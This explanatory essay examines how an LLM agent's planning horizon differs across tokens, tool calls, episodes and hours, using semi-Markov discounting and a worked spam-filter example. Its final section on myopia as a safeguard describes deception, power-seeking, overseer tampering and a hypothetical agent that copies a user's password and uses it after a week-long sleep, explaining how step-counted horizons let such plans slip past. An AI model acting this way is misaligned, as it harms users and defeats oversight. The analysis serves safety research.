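# What counts as an AI agent's planning horizon when it can wait

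## How LLM agents wait, and the units that measure how long they run

A planning horizon is the stretch of the future that a decision-maker considers when choosing what to do. A factory that sets its production every Monday gets the same number whether it counts its horizon in weeks or in decisions. The two counts can differ for an LLM agent, which is a large language model that runs in a loop, writing text, calling outside software and reading what comes back. Such an agent can write a few lines, start a job that takes two days and do nothing until the job ends, so its plan is very short when measured in text but very long when measured in hours.

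The difference matters for AI safety. Some researchers argue that agents that ignore distant consequences are less dangerous, and others test agents on "long-horizon" tasks to find out what they could do without supervision. Both groups need a unit to measure horizons, and wall-clock time, which includes idle time, can give the opposite answer to a count of words or actions.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only reads and writes text, in tokens (words or parts of words). The harness makes it an agent by running its tool calls, keeping its context (the text the model reads each time it runs) and controlling when it runs again. The harness is the software around the model, and a tool call is one request from the model to outside software, for example to run a command.

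*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

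Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a worked example for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, then edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally, it writes a one-line report. The session has five tool calls but four "turns" by Anthropic's count, because Anthropic and GitHub both use the word for one pass through the loop. For Bolin, a turn runs from the user's message to the final answer, so the whole session would be one turn. "Step" is a safer word for one decision by the agent and everything up to the next response on which it can base a new decision. Reading the two files is one step with two tool calls, because the model requested both before seeing the contents of either.

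Duration plays no part in this cycle. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the loop as changes to a tuple (S, L_in, L_out, T_in, T_out). S is the whole system, made up of the model, a tool runner and a runtime that passes text between them. The other entries are the inputs and outputs of the model (L) and the tool (T). An "infer" rule runs the model on L_in and fills L_out. An "invoke" rule extracts a tool call from L_out, places it in T_in and adds a record of it to L_in. The tool runner then executes the call, and the runtime adds the result to L_in for the next round. The "temporal" in the title refers to the order of actions, not their duration. For instance, an agent must authenticate a customer before it opens the customer's orders.

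Kamath and colleagues do not discuss waiting, but under their definition a call that returns after a twentieth of a second and one that returns after two days are the same transition. The model has no information about how long it waited unless the tool's output or the harness puts a time into the context.

### Forms of waiting

A waiting action is any action whose main effect is to let time pass. The simplest is a blocking call, where the harness does not run the model again until the command has finished. According to Anthropic's tools reference, Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, and the model can raise this limit to as much as ten. If the command is still running when the limit is reached, the harness usually moves it to the background and the loop continues, but it stops commands that start with "sleep" instead.

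That exception exists because agents also sleep on purpose. Orgo's *Wait* action lets an agent that operates a virtual computer pause the machine for up to 60 seconds, and the request blocks until the pause ends. An agent with command-line access needs no special action because it can write a sleep command or a loop of them. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a Monitor tool to Claude Code so that the agent could follow something like a training run without "a Bash sleep loop holding the turn open" (Bash is a common command-line program). Monitor runs a small script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model as a new message. Between messages, the model can do other work or nothing.

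Polling means checking at intervals whether something has finished. It uses tokens only if a model does the checking. OpenAI offers developers a background mode for long model responses. The request returns at once with a status, and the developer's program asks again for as long as the status is "queued" or "in_progress". Several of OpenAI's code samples sleep for two seconds between requests. No model reads those intermediate replies, so they use no tokens. In Claude Code's loop command, the model itself does the checking, so every check uses tokens. The harness runs a prompt repeatedly, and if the user has set no interval, the model picks the next delay after each round, from one minute to one hour. It picks short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending.

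An asynchronous job continues after the call that started it has returned, and its outcome reaches the agent later, as a deferred result. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, supports such jobs through a feature called *Tasks*. When a request is expected to take a long time, the server returns a handle instead of the result. The handle contains an identifier, a status, a lifetime and a suggested polling interval. The client, the program on the agent's side, polls with the identifier until the status is "completed", and the reply then includes the result. If the client crashes or loses its connection, it can resume polling with the same identifier. The listed uses include model training jobs that take minutes or hours. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, Tasks began as an experimental feature in the November 2025 specification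 and became an extension in the July 2026 one.

While such a job runs, the agent can idle or work on something else. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle that choice.

The last form is a scheduled wake-up after the run has stopped. With OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex can start again every few minutes, daily or weekly. A "thread automation" returns to the same conversation with its context intact, while a standalone automation starts a fresh run each time. Claude Code has both short-lived and durable schedules. Session tasks run only while the program is open, and recurring ones expire after seven days. Anthropic's cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off.

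In most of these products a person sets the schedule or at least asks for one. OpenAI has worked on a version for Codex in which the model does more of the scheduling. Gizmodo reported in August 2026 on code for a "Persistent mode" that would keep the agent working until the user puts it to sleep. According to a blog post on that code, *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), the model would wake every one to three minutes during active work, check, act if necessary and sleep again, with longer gaps when progress is slow. Before each sleep it would have to write down its goal, the recent status, the criteria for being finished and the time of the next check. OpenAI had not switched the mode on by early September. Any agent that waits keeps its plan across the gap as text, which can be the old context, a summary of it or a note like the one Codex would write.

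### Three plans

Three invented plans for improving a user's spam filter show how much measurements in different units can diverge. In plan A, the agent patches the filter's rules by hand as a quick workaround. This takes 20 tool calls, 8,000 model-written tokens and ten minutes, and the result is worth 60 to the user. In plan B, the agent retrains the filter by submitting a training job, sleeping and then reading the result. This takes 3 calls, 600 tokens and 48 hours, and the result is worth 100. In plan C, the agent finishes in a few seconds after making a single call, which schedules a command to run a week after the session closes. Plan C has no assigned value because it matters here only for when its effect arrives.

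| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 20 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Tokens written | 8,000 | 600 | fewer than 600 | A |
| Wall-clock time until the run ends | 10 minutes | 48 hours | a few seconds | B |
| Wall-clock time until the last planned effect | 10 minutes | 48 hours | about a week | C |

Plan A uses about thirteen times as many tokens as plan B, but plan B lasts 288 times as long. A limit of ten tool calls per run would stop plan A but not plan B, while a one-hour limit would stop plan B. Plan C stays within both limits, even though its effect comes later than those of A and B.

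The limits that developers set on agents have the same gaps. Anthropic lets developers cap a Claude Code run by turns or by money spent, which it calculates from token usage. A two-day sleep inside one call would use one turn and hardly any money, so neither cap would end it, but a time limit on commands would. Sleep also doesn't fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Time does affect cost in one small way, because providers store the computation for a prompt for reuse on the next call, and this store expires. Claude Code therefore starts each run of a five-minute recurring task 15 seconds early, before a five-minute store expires.

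Tool calls and tokens are also weak units because they depend on how the agent waits. Plan B takes three calls only if a single action can cover the whole 48 hours. If the agent instead checks on the job every hour, the longest delay that Claude Code's loop allows when the model sets the pace, it makes one call to submit the job, 48 to check on it and one to read the result. At plan B's rate of 200 tokens a call, those 50 calls use 10,000 tokens. Plan B is then longer than plan A in both units, although its job, delay and result haven't changed. With Orgo's 60-second pauses, the wait alone would take 2,880 calls.

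Current software can still carry out plan B in roughly its short form. At Claude Code's default settings, the time limit on a blocking call is too short for it, and a background command in an unattended session gets at most two hours unless someone raises the limit. But neither limit applies to a training job that runs on an outside service, and the agent can set a one-time reminder for two days later, as long as the session stays open. Plan C needs a scheduler that keeps running after the session ends. Anthropic's cloud tasks do, but they start a new run of the agent rather than a bare command. An operating system's ordinary scheduler, on a machine that stays on, would run the command without involving a model.

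An episode is the stretch of behaviour that a training process treats as one unit when it gives reward. Episodes are harder to count because their boundaries depend on how developers set up the training, and the plan alone doesn't determine them. If the reward comes only after the job's result, all of plan B fits into one episode. If the reward comes when the agent goes to sleep, the result falls outside the episode. A harness can also end the run when the agent goes to sleep and start a new one to read the result. Plan B then consists of two trajectories (a trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations in a run), and the developers decide whether these make up one episode or two.

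### What a horizon measures

People use "horizon" for at least four quantities. Each could be measured in tokens, tool calls, episodes or hours, so choosing a unit doesn't settle which quantity to measure.

Execution length is how long a run lasts, and the first three rows of the table give it for the three plans. Planning depth is how far ahead the agent considers consequences when it chooses. One can be long while the other is short. An agent that polls a deployment for a week has a long execution length in hours, but it may never think further ahead than its next check. An agent that picks plan C because of what the command will do is looking a week ahead, even though it runs for only seconds.

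The optimization horizon is a property of training. It is how long after an action the resulting rewards can still affect how training changes the agent. Suppose each training episode ends when the session closes, and no later result affects any reward. Then what plan C's command does a week later can't make the agent more or less likely to choose such a plan again. The same is true of the results of plan B's job if the reward comes before the job finishes, even though plan B looks like ordinary, useful work.

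The horizon of concern is how far into the future the agent's goals reach. It can be longer than the planning depth, as when an agent has a goal about next year but cannot predict anything past this afternoon. An agent might also carry out plan B carefully but have a horizon of concern that ends when it reads the result. Execution length is easy to log, and the optimization horizon follows from how developers set up training, but planning depth and the horizon of concern have to be inferred from behaviour or from the model's internals. A log of plan C would show one tool call and a few seconds of activity, whether the agent had goals reaching a week ahead or was following an instruction to schedule the command.

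A cap of 20 tool calls limits an agent's execution length, measured in tool calls, but doesn't limit how far ahead the agent plans or determine what its goals are. The unit also matters when an agent gives less weight to later rewards. Whether it prefers plan B's reward of 100 to plan A's reward of 60 can depend on whether it counts the delay in steps or in hours.

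## Theory: planning and discounting when actions last different lengths of time

The standard mathematical model of sequential choice has no natural place for a two-day sleep. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state, which depends only on the previous state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on under its policy, and values obey the Bellman equation:

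V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R + γ V(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action the policy picks, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. R is the reward for that transition, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth 99 if it arrives one step later and about 98 if it arrives two steps later.

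Every action in this model takes exactly one step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) points out that the model includes no courses of action that last a variable amount of time. A 48-hour blocking call and a quick look at a file therefore both delay later rewards by one step.

### Adding duration to the Bellman equation

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) repairs this by giving each action a duration. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, writes N for the number of time units that an action takes, and the equation becomes:

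V(s) = Σ P(s′, N | s, a) [R + γ^N V(s′)]

The sum now runs over durations as well as next states, and γ is raised to the power N. The reward R can also depend on N. If a long action gives a reward only at its end, R has to include the discount for the time until then.

Because the discount is γ raised to the number of hours elapsed, it doesn't depend on how an agent divides up its waiting. Since γ^24 × γ^24 = γ^48, one sleep of 48 hours has the same discount as two of 24 hours or 48 of one hour.

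Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, let a duration τ be any positive number and replace γ^N with e^(−βτ). The discount rate β is related to γ by γ = e^(−β), so a factor of 0.98 per hour corresponds to a β of about 0.0202 per hour. If every action takes one unit of time, their model reduces to an ordinary MDP. They tested a learning algorithm for this model on a queueing problem in which the agent sends each arriving customer to one of two servers. Customers arrive at random moments, so the time between decisions varies. When the servers are equally fast, the best rule is to send each customer to the shorter queue, and the algorithm moved slowly towards that rule over 150,000 updates.

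A learner that ignores how long actions last can choose the wrong route. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed this in a small grid world in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. The agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for crossing the third row anywhere except in the rightmost column. One decision could move it four cells in the leftmost column but only one in the top row. Three standard algorithms counted each decision as one step, so they discounted the goal wrongly and learned to accept the penalty for a route that looked faster. The semi-Markov versions of all three found the best route.

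Another fix keeps the ordinary MDP and divides time into equal ticks, so that a long wait becomes many "keep waiting" actions. Fatemi and colleagues tried this too, on records of 28,444 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust at each visit. Visits were between one day and three months apart. When they filled the gaps with estimated daily data, "maintain the dose" far outnumbered the other choices, and the algorithm learned to recommend it most of the time. The semi-Markov version made more varied choices that were closer to the doctors'. This is weaker evidence than the grid world, where the best policy is known. Still, an LLM agent's log would have the same problem if someone divided a 48-hour sleep into 2,880 one-minute ticks.

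None of these papers is about language models, though their equations apply to any agent that decides at separate moments. The applications to LLM agents and all the values for the spam-filter plans are extrapolations from those equations, not published results.

### Waiting as an option

Semi-Markov theory treats a long action as indivisible. Sutton and colleagues break it into steps by describing it as an option. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that the agent follows while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an agent can start the option of opening a door only where there is a door. It then reaches for the knob and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP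 with a fixed set of options, each of which runs to its end, is an SMDP.

"Sleep until the job finishes" fits this definition. The agent can start the option whenever a job is running, its policy is to do nothing, and the option ends when the job does. "Sleep for two hours" requires extending the definition, because the state of the environment may not show how long the agent has slept. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose termination depends on everything that has happened since they began, including the time elapsed.

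In their main illustration, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal in a doorway. After two rounds of computation, a planning algorithm that used single moves had values for only the cells near the goal. When the researchers gave it options for walking from any cell in a room to one of its doorways, it had a complete optimal policy after two rounds. The discount factor was 0.9 per single move in both cases. Options reduced the number of decisions the planner had to look ahead without shortening the time needed to reach the goal. Similarly, an LLM agent that plans to submit a job, sleep and read the result looks three decisions and 48 hours ahead.

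An agent can also do better by reconsidering an option while it runs. At each time step it compares the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again, and it switches if stopping is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the policy worse. But the agent needs observations while the option runs. Fatemi and colleagues ruled out such interruptions for warfarin because they had no observations between visits, and an agent inside a blocking call likewise observes nothing until the call returns. Claude Code's Monitor tool passes a script's output to the model line by line, so the agent can interrupt the same wait.

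### When duration makes no difference

If γ equals 1, then γ^N equals 1 for every N, and the equation no longer depends on how long an action takes. Dietterich notes that MDPs and SMDPs don't differ in his episodic setting, where rewards add up without discounting until the agent reaches a final state. Plan B (retraining the filter) would be worth 100 and plan A (patching it by hand) 60, even if the training job took 48 years.

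This holds only if nothing else in the problem depends on time. In Dietterich's own example, a taxi loses 1 for each action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger, so a longer route is worse even without discounting. These penalties also need a unit. A penalty per call cannot make plan A better than plan B, because plan A makes more calls and earns less. But a penalty of c per hour leaves 60 − c/6 for plan A and 100 − 48c for plan B, so plan A is better once c exceeds about 0.84.

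The unit also matters to an agent that repeats a plan indefinitely and wants the highest average reward. If the agent never ran out of filters to fix, plan A would earn 360 per hour and plan B about 2. Per call, plan A would earn 3 and plan B about 33.

### Deadlines in decisions and in hours

A deadline brings duration back even when γ is 1. Suppose first that the agent may make only n more decisions. Its value then depends on n as well as on the state:

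V(s, n) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R + V(s′, n − 1)]

If it has T hours instead, each action uses up its own duration τ:

V(s, T) = Σ P(s′, τ | s, a) [R + V(s′, T − τ)]

In both cases the value is zero once nothing remains, and a reward that would come after the limit doesn't count.

Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, measure the horizon as elapsed time, counted in whole time steps. Chen, Guo and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Stopping Time on Semi-Markov Processes with Finite Horizon*, measure it in continuous time. If a decision-maker starts with a horizon of s and the first action takes t₁, s − t₁ is left for the next choice. Allamigeon, Boyet and Gaubert (2021) call this remaining horizon the "time remaining to live" in *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Petri Nets*, which models emergency call centres in Paris.

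A time limit and a decision limit lead to different choices between the two spam-filter plans. An agent with at least 48 hours picks plan B, one with between ten minutes and 48 hours picks plan A, and one with less time can complete neither. If the limit is in decisions and each call is one decision, plan A is never the best choice, since an agent with the 20 calls for plan A also has the three for plan B. With hourly checks, however, plan B takes 50 calls, and plan A is best for any limit from 20 to 49.

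A limit on hours and a limit on the number of decisions do not imply each other. To rule out infinitely many events before the deadline, Chen and colleagues have to assume that, from every state, the next event has at least some fixed positive chance of taking longer than some fixed positive time. An LLM agent meets a condition of this kind because every model call takes a little time, so a limit on hours also limits its decisions. A limit on decisions limits hours only if each action has a maximum length, which a sleep command or a blocking call may lack.

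When durations are uncertain, relying on the average can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose plan B's job is equally likely to take 24 or 72 hours. Its average duration is still 48 hours, but the job has only an even chance of finishing within a 60-hour limit, so plan B is worth 50, less than plan A.

Long actions can also make a problem easier to learn. Drappo and colleagues study regret, the reward that a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy. Their upper limit on regret rises with the number of decisions in an episode, which is roughly the episode's length divided by the average duration of an action. A 48-hour episode holds 5,760 decisions at plan A's average of 30 seconds a call, but only three at plan B's average of 16 hours. The limit also depends on the episode's length in time steps, so longer actions don't remove the effect of a long episode. The result may not transfer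 to language models, because it is for an algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every state, and they don't.

When a deadline is set in hours, the best action depends on the time left. An agent therefore needs a clock to follow the best policy, and an LLM agent may not have one. Boyan and Littman (2000) made time part of the state and found exact solutions for problems such as planning a route by public transport, where the available options depend on the time of day. Learning such a policy from data can be harder. When Fatemi and colleagues added time to the state in the warfarin problem, training hardly converged, which they attributed to too few examples for each combination of time and health.

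### The discounted values of plans A and B

A plan's discounted value is its final reward multiplied by γ once for every unit of delay. Plan A takes 20 calls, 8,000 tokens and ten minutes, and plan B takes 3 calls, 600 tokens and 48 hours. If γ is 0.99 per call, plan A is worth 60 × 0.99^20, or 49.1, and plan B is worth 100 × 0.99^3, or 97.0. The last column of the table gives plan B's value if the agent checks on the job every hour, which brings the plan to 50 calls and 10,000 tokens.

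| Discount factor | Plan A | Plan B, one sleep | Plan B, hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per call | 49.1 | 97.0 | 60.5 |
| 0.9999 per token | 27.0 | 94.2 | 36.8 |
| 0.98 per hour | 59.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

The preferred plan changes from B to A when the discount is applied by the hour instead of by the call or token. The three discount factors are arbitrary, but this change doesn't depend on their exact values. With one long sleep, plan B uses fewer calls and tokens than plan A and has a larger reward, so it is the better choice at every factor below 1 in those units. Only a discount by the hour can favour plan A, and it does so at any factor below about 0.989, where 60γ^(1/6) equals 100γ^48.

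Discounting by the call also makes a plan's value depend on the harness. Hourly checks reduce plan B's value from 97.0 to 60.5, although the job finishes at the same moment. With Orgo's 60-second pauses, the plan would take 2,882 calls and be worth less than a billionth. An agent that discounts by the call therefore has a reason to avoid checking on its jobs, even when checking would give it useful information. Under hourly discounting, checks lower the value only if they take time or use other resources.

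A plan's value also depends on when the reward arrives, and the table assumes it all arrives at the end. In Bradtke and Duff's model, reward can build up during an action, and a constant rate r over a time τ is worth r(1 − e^(−βτ))/β. If plan B's 100 came in evenly over the 48 hours, it would be worth 64.0 at a discount factor of 0.98 per hour, which is more than plan A. An uncertain duration also raises plan B's value slightly. If the reward comes at the end and the job takes 24 or 72 hours with equal probability, plan B is worth 42.5 instead of 37.9, because finishing a day early raises the value by more than finishing a day late lowers it.

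An agent that does not have to block while a job runs can carry out both plans. It submits the training job, patches the rules while the job runs, and later replaces the patched filter with the retrained one, which adds 40 to the 60 already gained from patching. With a discount factor of 0.98 per hour, this combination is worth 75.0, more than either plan alone. With a factor of 0.99 per call, it is worth 80.3, because the 20 calls of patching delay the job's result as measured in calls. Plan B alone is worth 97.0 at that rate, so an agent that discounts by the call prefers sleeping for two days to patching the rules while it waits.

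### Effective horizons

Researchers often summarize a discount factor γ by an effective horizon, the distance beyond which rewards don't matter much. The usual formula is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 calls for 0.99 per call, 10,000 tokens for 0.9999 per token and 50 hours for 0.98 per hour. The result is in the same unit as the discounting. An effective horizon of 100 calls covers 50 minutes at plan A's pace and 1,600 hours, more than two months, at plan B's.

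"Effective horizon" is a loose description of 1/(1 − γ), because discounting is gradual and doesn't start or stop there. Plan B ends two hours before the 50-hour horizon and still loses 62% of its value, and about 37% of the total weight of future rewards lies beyond the horizon.

A more general definition works for any pattern of discounting. Let γ_k be the weight on a reward in step k, and let Γ_t be the sum of all weights from step t onwards. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε. These k steps contain all but a share ε of the remaining weight. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), Hutter uses the same definition with ε set to one half. He also defines a "quasi-horizon", the ratio Γ_k/γ_k, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when the discount factor γ is constant. Hutter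 writes that, by these measures, an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no further than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead.

| Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ) | Half of the weight | 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per call | 100 calls | 69 calls | 299 calls |
| 0.9999 per token | 10,000 tokens | 6,932 tokens | 29,956 tokens |
| 0.98 per hour | 50 hours | 35 hours | 149 hours |

Leike proves that, under the general definition, an agent that ignores everything beyond its ε-effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same bound. The bound relies on a maximum reward per step. If an agent's only options are small rewards and one large reward far in the future, the large one can still determine what it chooses.

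The definition also covers horizons that change. Under a fixed deadline, the effective horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the weight on step k is proportional to 1/k², the horizon grows with the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a growing horizon of this kind in simulated agents and found that it affected when they collected distant rewards.

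All of these papers measure time in interaction cycles, each with one action and one observation. A cycle corresponds to one step of an LLM agent, so a 48-hour blocking call counts as one cycle. An agent that sleeps for a year, one month at a time, goes through twelve cycles.

### Discounting as a chance of interruption

A discount factor can represent the risk of interruption instead of impatience. Suppose there is a 2% chance every hour that something ends the plan for good. A reward 48 hours away then has a 0.98^48, or 38%, chance of arriving, so plan B has an expected reward of 37.9 even for an agent that doesn't mind waiting. In this interpretation, 1/(1 − γ) is the average time until the interruption, which is 50 hours here.

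In an early paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter connects discounting to a system's survival. How long people run a system often depends on the quality of its output, so good results shouldn't come too late. He argues that an exponential discount is appropriate if the system's survival in each cycle depends on the reward it has earned so far. He adds that any discount introduces a time-scale.

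If γ stands for a hazard, the right unit depends on what ends plans. The risk of a power cut, an expired session or a user changing their mind grows with every hour, whether or not the model is running. Mistyped commands and misread outputs become more likely with every call, and an agent makes none while it waits. Some benchmark researchers use a third unit, estimating failure rates per unit of task length. An agent usually faces both hourly and per-call hazards. If each call has a 1% chance of ruining the plan and each hour a 2% chance, plan A is worth 48.9 and plan B 36.8. Because plan A makes more calls, the risk per call lowers its value more, and the break-even hourly hazard rises from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

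Software design can change the hazard. If a client using the Tasks feature of the Model Context Protocol crashes during the wait, the result is delayed but not lost. If the job's result exists only in an open session on someone's laptop, closing the laptop may lose it. So an agent could have good reason to discount the same 48-hour wait steeply in one harness and barely at all in another.

The hazard can also vary over time. If the user shuts the laptop at six every evening, most of the day's risk falls at that moment. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026), a paper on investment, allows for an uncertain end, such as the investor's death, by using a discount factor that depends on both the present date and the date of the reward. A constant hourly discount factor depends only on the gap between the two, so it would be wrong for the laptop both at noon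 and at five to six.

### The value of waiting for information

So far, waiting has been a drawback that the agent accepts to get a better result. Waiting can also be useful in itself, if the agent learns something in the meantime and can still change its mind. Mathematicians study such choices as optimal stopping problems. In Chen and colleagues' version, a process moves from state to state at irregular times, and after each move the decision-maker either continues or stops. Continuing carries a penalty per unit of time. Stopping early carries a one-off penalty, like the fee for breaking a lease, and at the deadline the process ends anyway. They show that this is an SMDP with two actions, so methods for solving SMDPs can also find the best moment to stop. The decision-maker can stop only when the process moves, much as an agent that uses the Monitor tool can react only when a new line of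 output arrives.

Suppose the retrained filter is ready, and the agent can install it now or wait 24 hours for a test report. The filter is equally likely to be good, which has a value of 100, or to delete real mail, which has a value of −80. Installing it now has an expected value of 10. Waiting lets the agent install the filter only if the report is good, which has an expected value of 50 before discounting and 30.8 after applying a discount factor of 0.98 per hour. The option to wait is therefore worth 20.8, and waiting is the better choice as long as the report takes less than about 80 hours.

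Waiting has an advantage because the agent can't undo the damage. If it could remove a bad filter before the filter did any harm, installing at once would be worth 50, and waiting would only delay the benefit. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment. When a company can't recover the cost of a factory, the chance to wait and learn more has value, which the company gives up when it builds.

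If an agent discounts per call, this kind of waiting reduces the value of a reward very little. Waiting for the report takes one extra call, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per call, waiting is worth 49.5 whether the report takes a day or a year.

### When waiting costs nothing

An agent may never act if waiting has no penalty and keeps improving the result. In Hutter's example, an agent can choose action a, which gives no reward, or action b, which gives a reward only the first time it is chosen. If the agent first chooses b in cycle k, it receives (k − 1)/k, so each delay makes the reward slightly larger. An agent with a known last cycle waits until then to choose b, but one with no last cycle and no discount always has a reason to wait one more cycle, so it never receives a reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter makes the same point under the heading "Immortal agents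 are lazy", using the example of holidays that grow faster than the work needed to earn them.

This can happen even with a short horizon if the horizon moves along with the agent. Suppose the agent always looks two cycles ahead. In every cycle, it finds that choosing a now and b in the next cycle yields more reward than choosing b now. It therefore plans to choose b in the next cycle, but when that cycle comes, it postpones b again. Hutter uses this example to show that a moving horizon can produce agents that change their plans. A harness that gives an agent a fresh time budget at each wake-up could create the same pattern.

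Discounting stops the postponement if it applies to the delay. At 0.99 per cycle, Hutter's agent does equally well to act in the tenth or eleventh cycle, and worse in any other. Suppose instead that the reward is (h − 1)/h after h hours of waiting, and that the agent chooses the length of a single sleep. At a discount of 0.98 per hour, the best length is eight hours. At 0.99 per call, every sleep reduces the reward's value by the same 1%, so a longer sleep is always better and no best length exists. Hutter doesn't consider actions of different lengths, but the problem of his lazy agent recurs here despite a discount factor below 1, because the discount no longer applies to the hours of waiting.

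### Consistency in calendar time

A discount function is time-inconsistent if the plan that looks best today stops looking best later merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) builds on a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, discounting is consistent only when it applies a constant factor per unit of delay (exponential discounting). As *Being serious about non-commitment* explains, this is because a constant rate leaves the relative preference between two future plans unchanged as both come closer. Similarly, according to *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017), the best stopping times that an agent computes at different moments agree, in general, only if its discounting is exponential.

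People often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, which leads them to reverse their preferences as time passes. Hyperbolic discounting follows this pattern, and the simulated agents in *Generalised Discount Functions* procrastinated when they used it.

The semi-Markov equation with γ per hour passes Strotz's test, however irregular the agent's decisions are. A constant factor per decision discounts some hours more than others. A busy hour with 20 calls reduces the value of later rewards by 18%, and an hour asleep reduces it by at most 1%. Strotz's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a reward's weight depends on distance in time alone. Lattimore and Hutter also characterize the consistent functions in the wider class, where the weight can depend on more than that. A function is consistent if the relative weight of two rewards stays the same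 as the agent moves towards them. If the agent knows how many decisions lie between two dates, the relative weight of rewards on those dates is γ raised to that number, whether the agent evaluates it today or tomorrow. Its choices are therefore consistent over time, even though its discount per hour varies.

Preference reversals appear when the expected number of decisions changes. Suppose an agent has just woken up. It expects to make 20 calls in the next hour and one call an hour after that, and it discounts by 0.99 per call. It can have a reward of 90 after 24 hours or 100 after 25. It expects only one call between the two rewards, so it prefers to wait for the 100. After 24 hours it wakes up again and expects another busy hour. The 100 is now 20 calls away and worth only 81.8, so it takes the 90. If it had foreseen the second busy hour, it would have preferred the 90 from the start.

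The forecast causes this reversal, not the discount factor. But an LLM agent often can't forecast well, because the harness may decide how often to wake it, and a software update can replace one long sleep with a check every minute. An agent that discounts by the hour needs only an estimate of how long the job will take.

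## Conceptual arguments: whether short-sighted agents are safer, and in which unit

An agent that discounts the future steeply enough ignores distant rewards. AI safety researchers call such an agent myopic, and some see myopia as a possible safeguard, because an agent that doesn't care about later rewards has no reason to collect money, passwords or influence for later use. Researchers have variously defined "later" as after a single action, after the end of an episode, or beyond some distance in calendar time. These cutoffs are fairly close together for an agent that works without pause, but not for one that can sleep for a week. Most of the published arguments weren't written with sleeping agents in mind, so applying them to waiting and to the spam-filter plans is extrapolation.

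### The argument and its premises

Gathering power, deceiving people and resisting correction usually leave an agent worse off at first and better off only later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on designing myopic agents, describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later. An agent that gives no weight to anything after its horizon has no reason to do these things if the benefit comes after that horizon, because only the initial loss counts.

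Suppose the agent working on the spam filter could copy the user's mail password. Copying it would lower the value of today's work by 5, but the password would be worth 50 to the agent in a week. An agent that ignores everything after 24 hours leaves the password alone, because it counts only the loss of 5. An agent that looks 20 calls ahead counts the net gain of 45, because copying the password, sleeping for a week and then using it takes only three calls.

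Both agents are myopic under some definition, but the safety argument applies to only one of them. Applying it requires comparing the delay before the benefit with the agent's horizon in the same unit, and the delay for a crime or a political scheme is normally measured in days or months, not calls.

Even with the right unit, myopia doesn't prevent harm that benefits the agent before the horizon. An agent that wants approval for its current action has a reason to tamper with whatever produces the approval. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of altering the overseer's brain chemistry. Myopia also doesn't prevent mistakes. An agent trying to imitate people might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that people want paperclips and make far too many. Some proposals address resistance to being switched off directly, by shaping an agent's preferences about how long it runs.

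### Horizons counted in actions

The agents in *Open Problems with Myopia* are "time-limited myopic", meaning they give later rewards no weight (γ = 0 in the Bellman equation). The behavior this rules out depends on the unit γ applies to.

If γ is 0 per step, the agent counts only the reward of its current step, but a step can include a long wait. If the harness lets the agent submit the training job and wait for it to end in a single command, the result arrives within that step, and plan B is worth its full 100. If the agent has to submit the job in one call and wait for it in another, submitting earns no reward in its own step, and plan B is worth 0. With γ at 0 per hour, plan B is worth 0 either way. So if the horizon is measured in steps, a small change to the harness can make an agent that ignored results a minute away act for one that is two days away.

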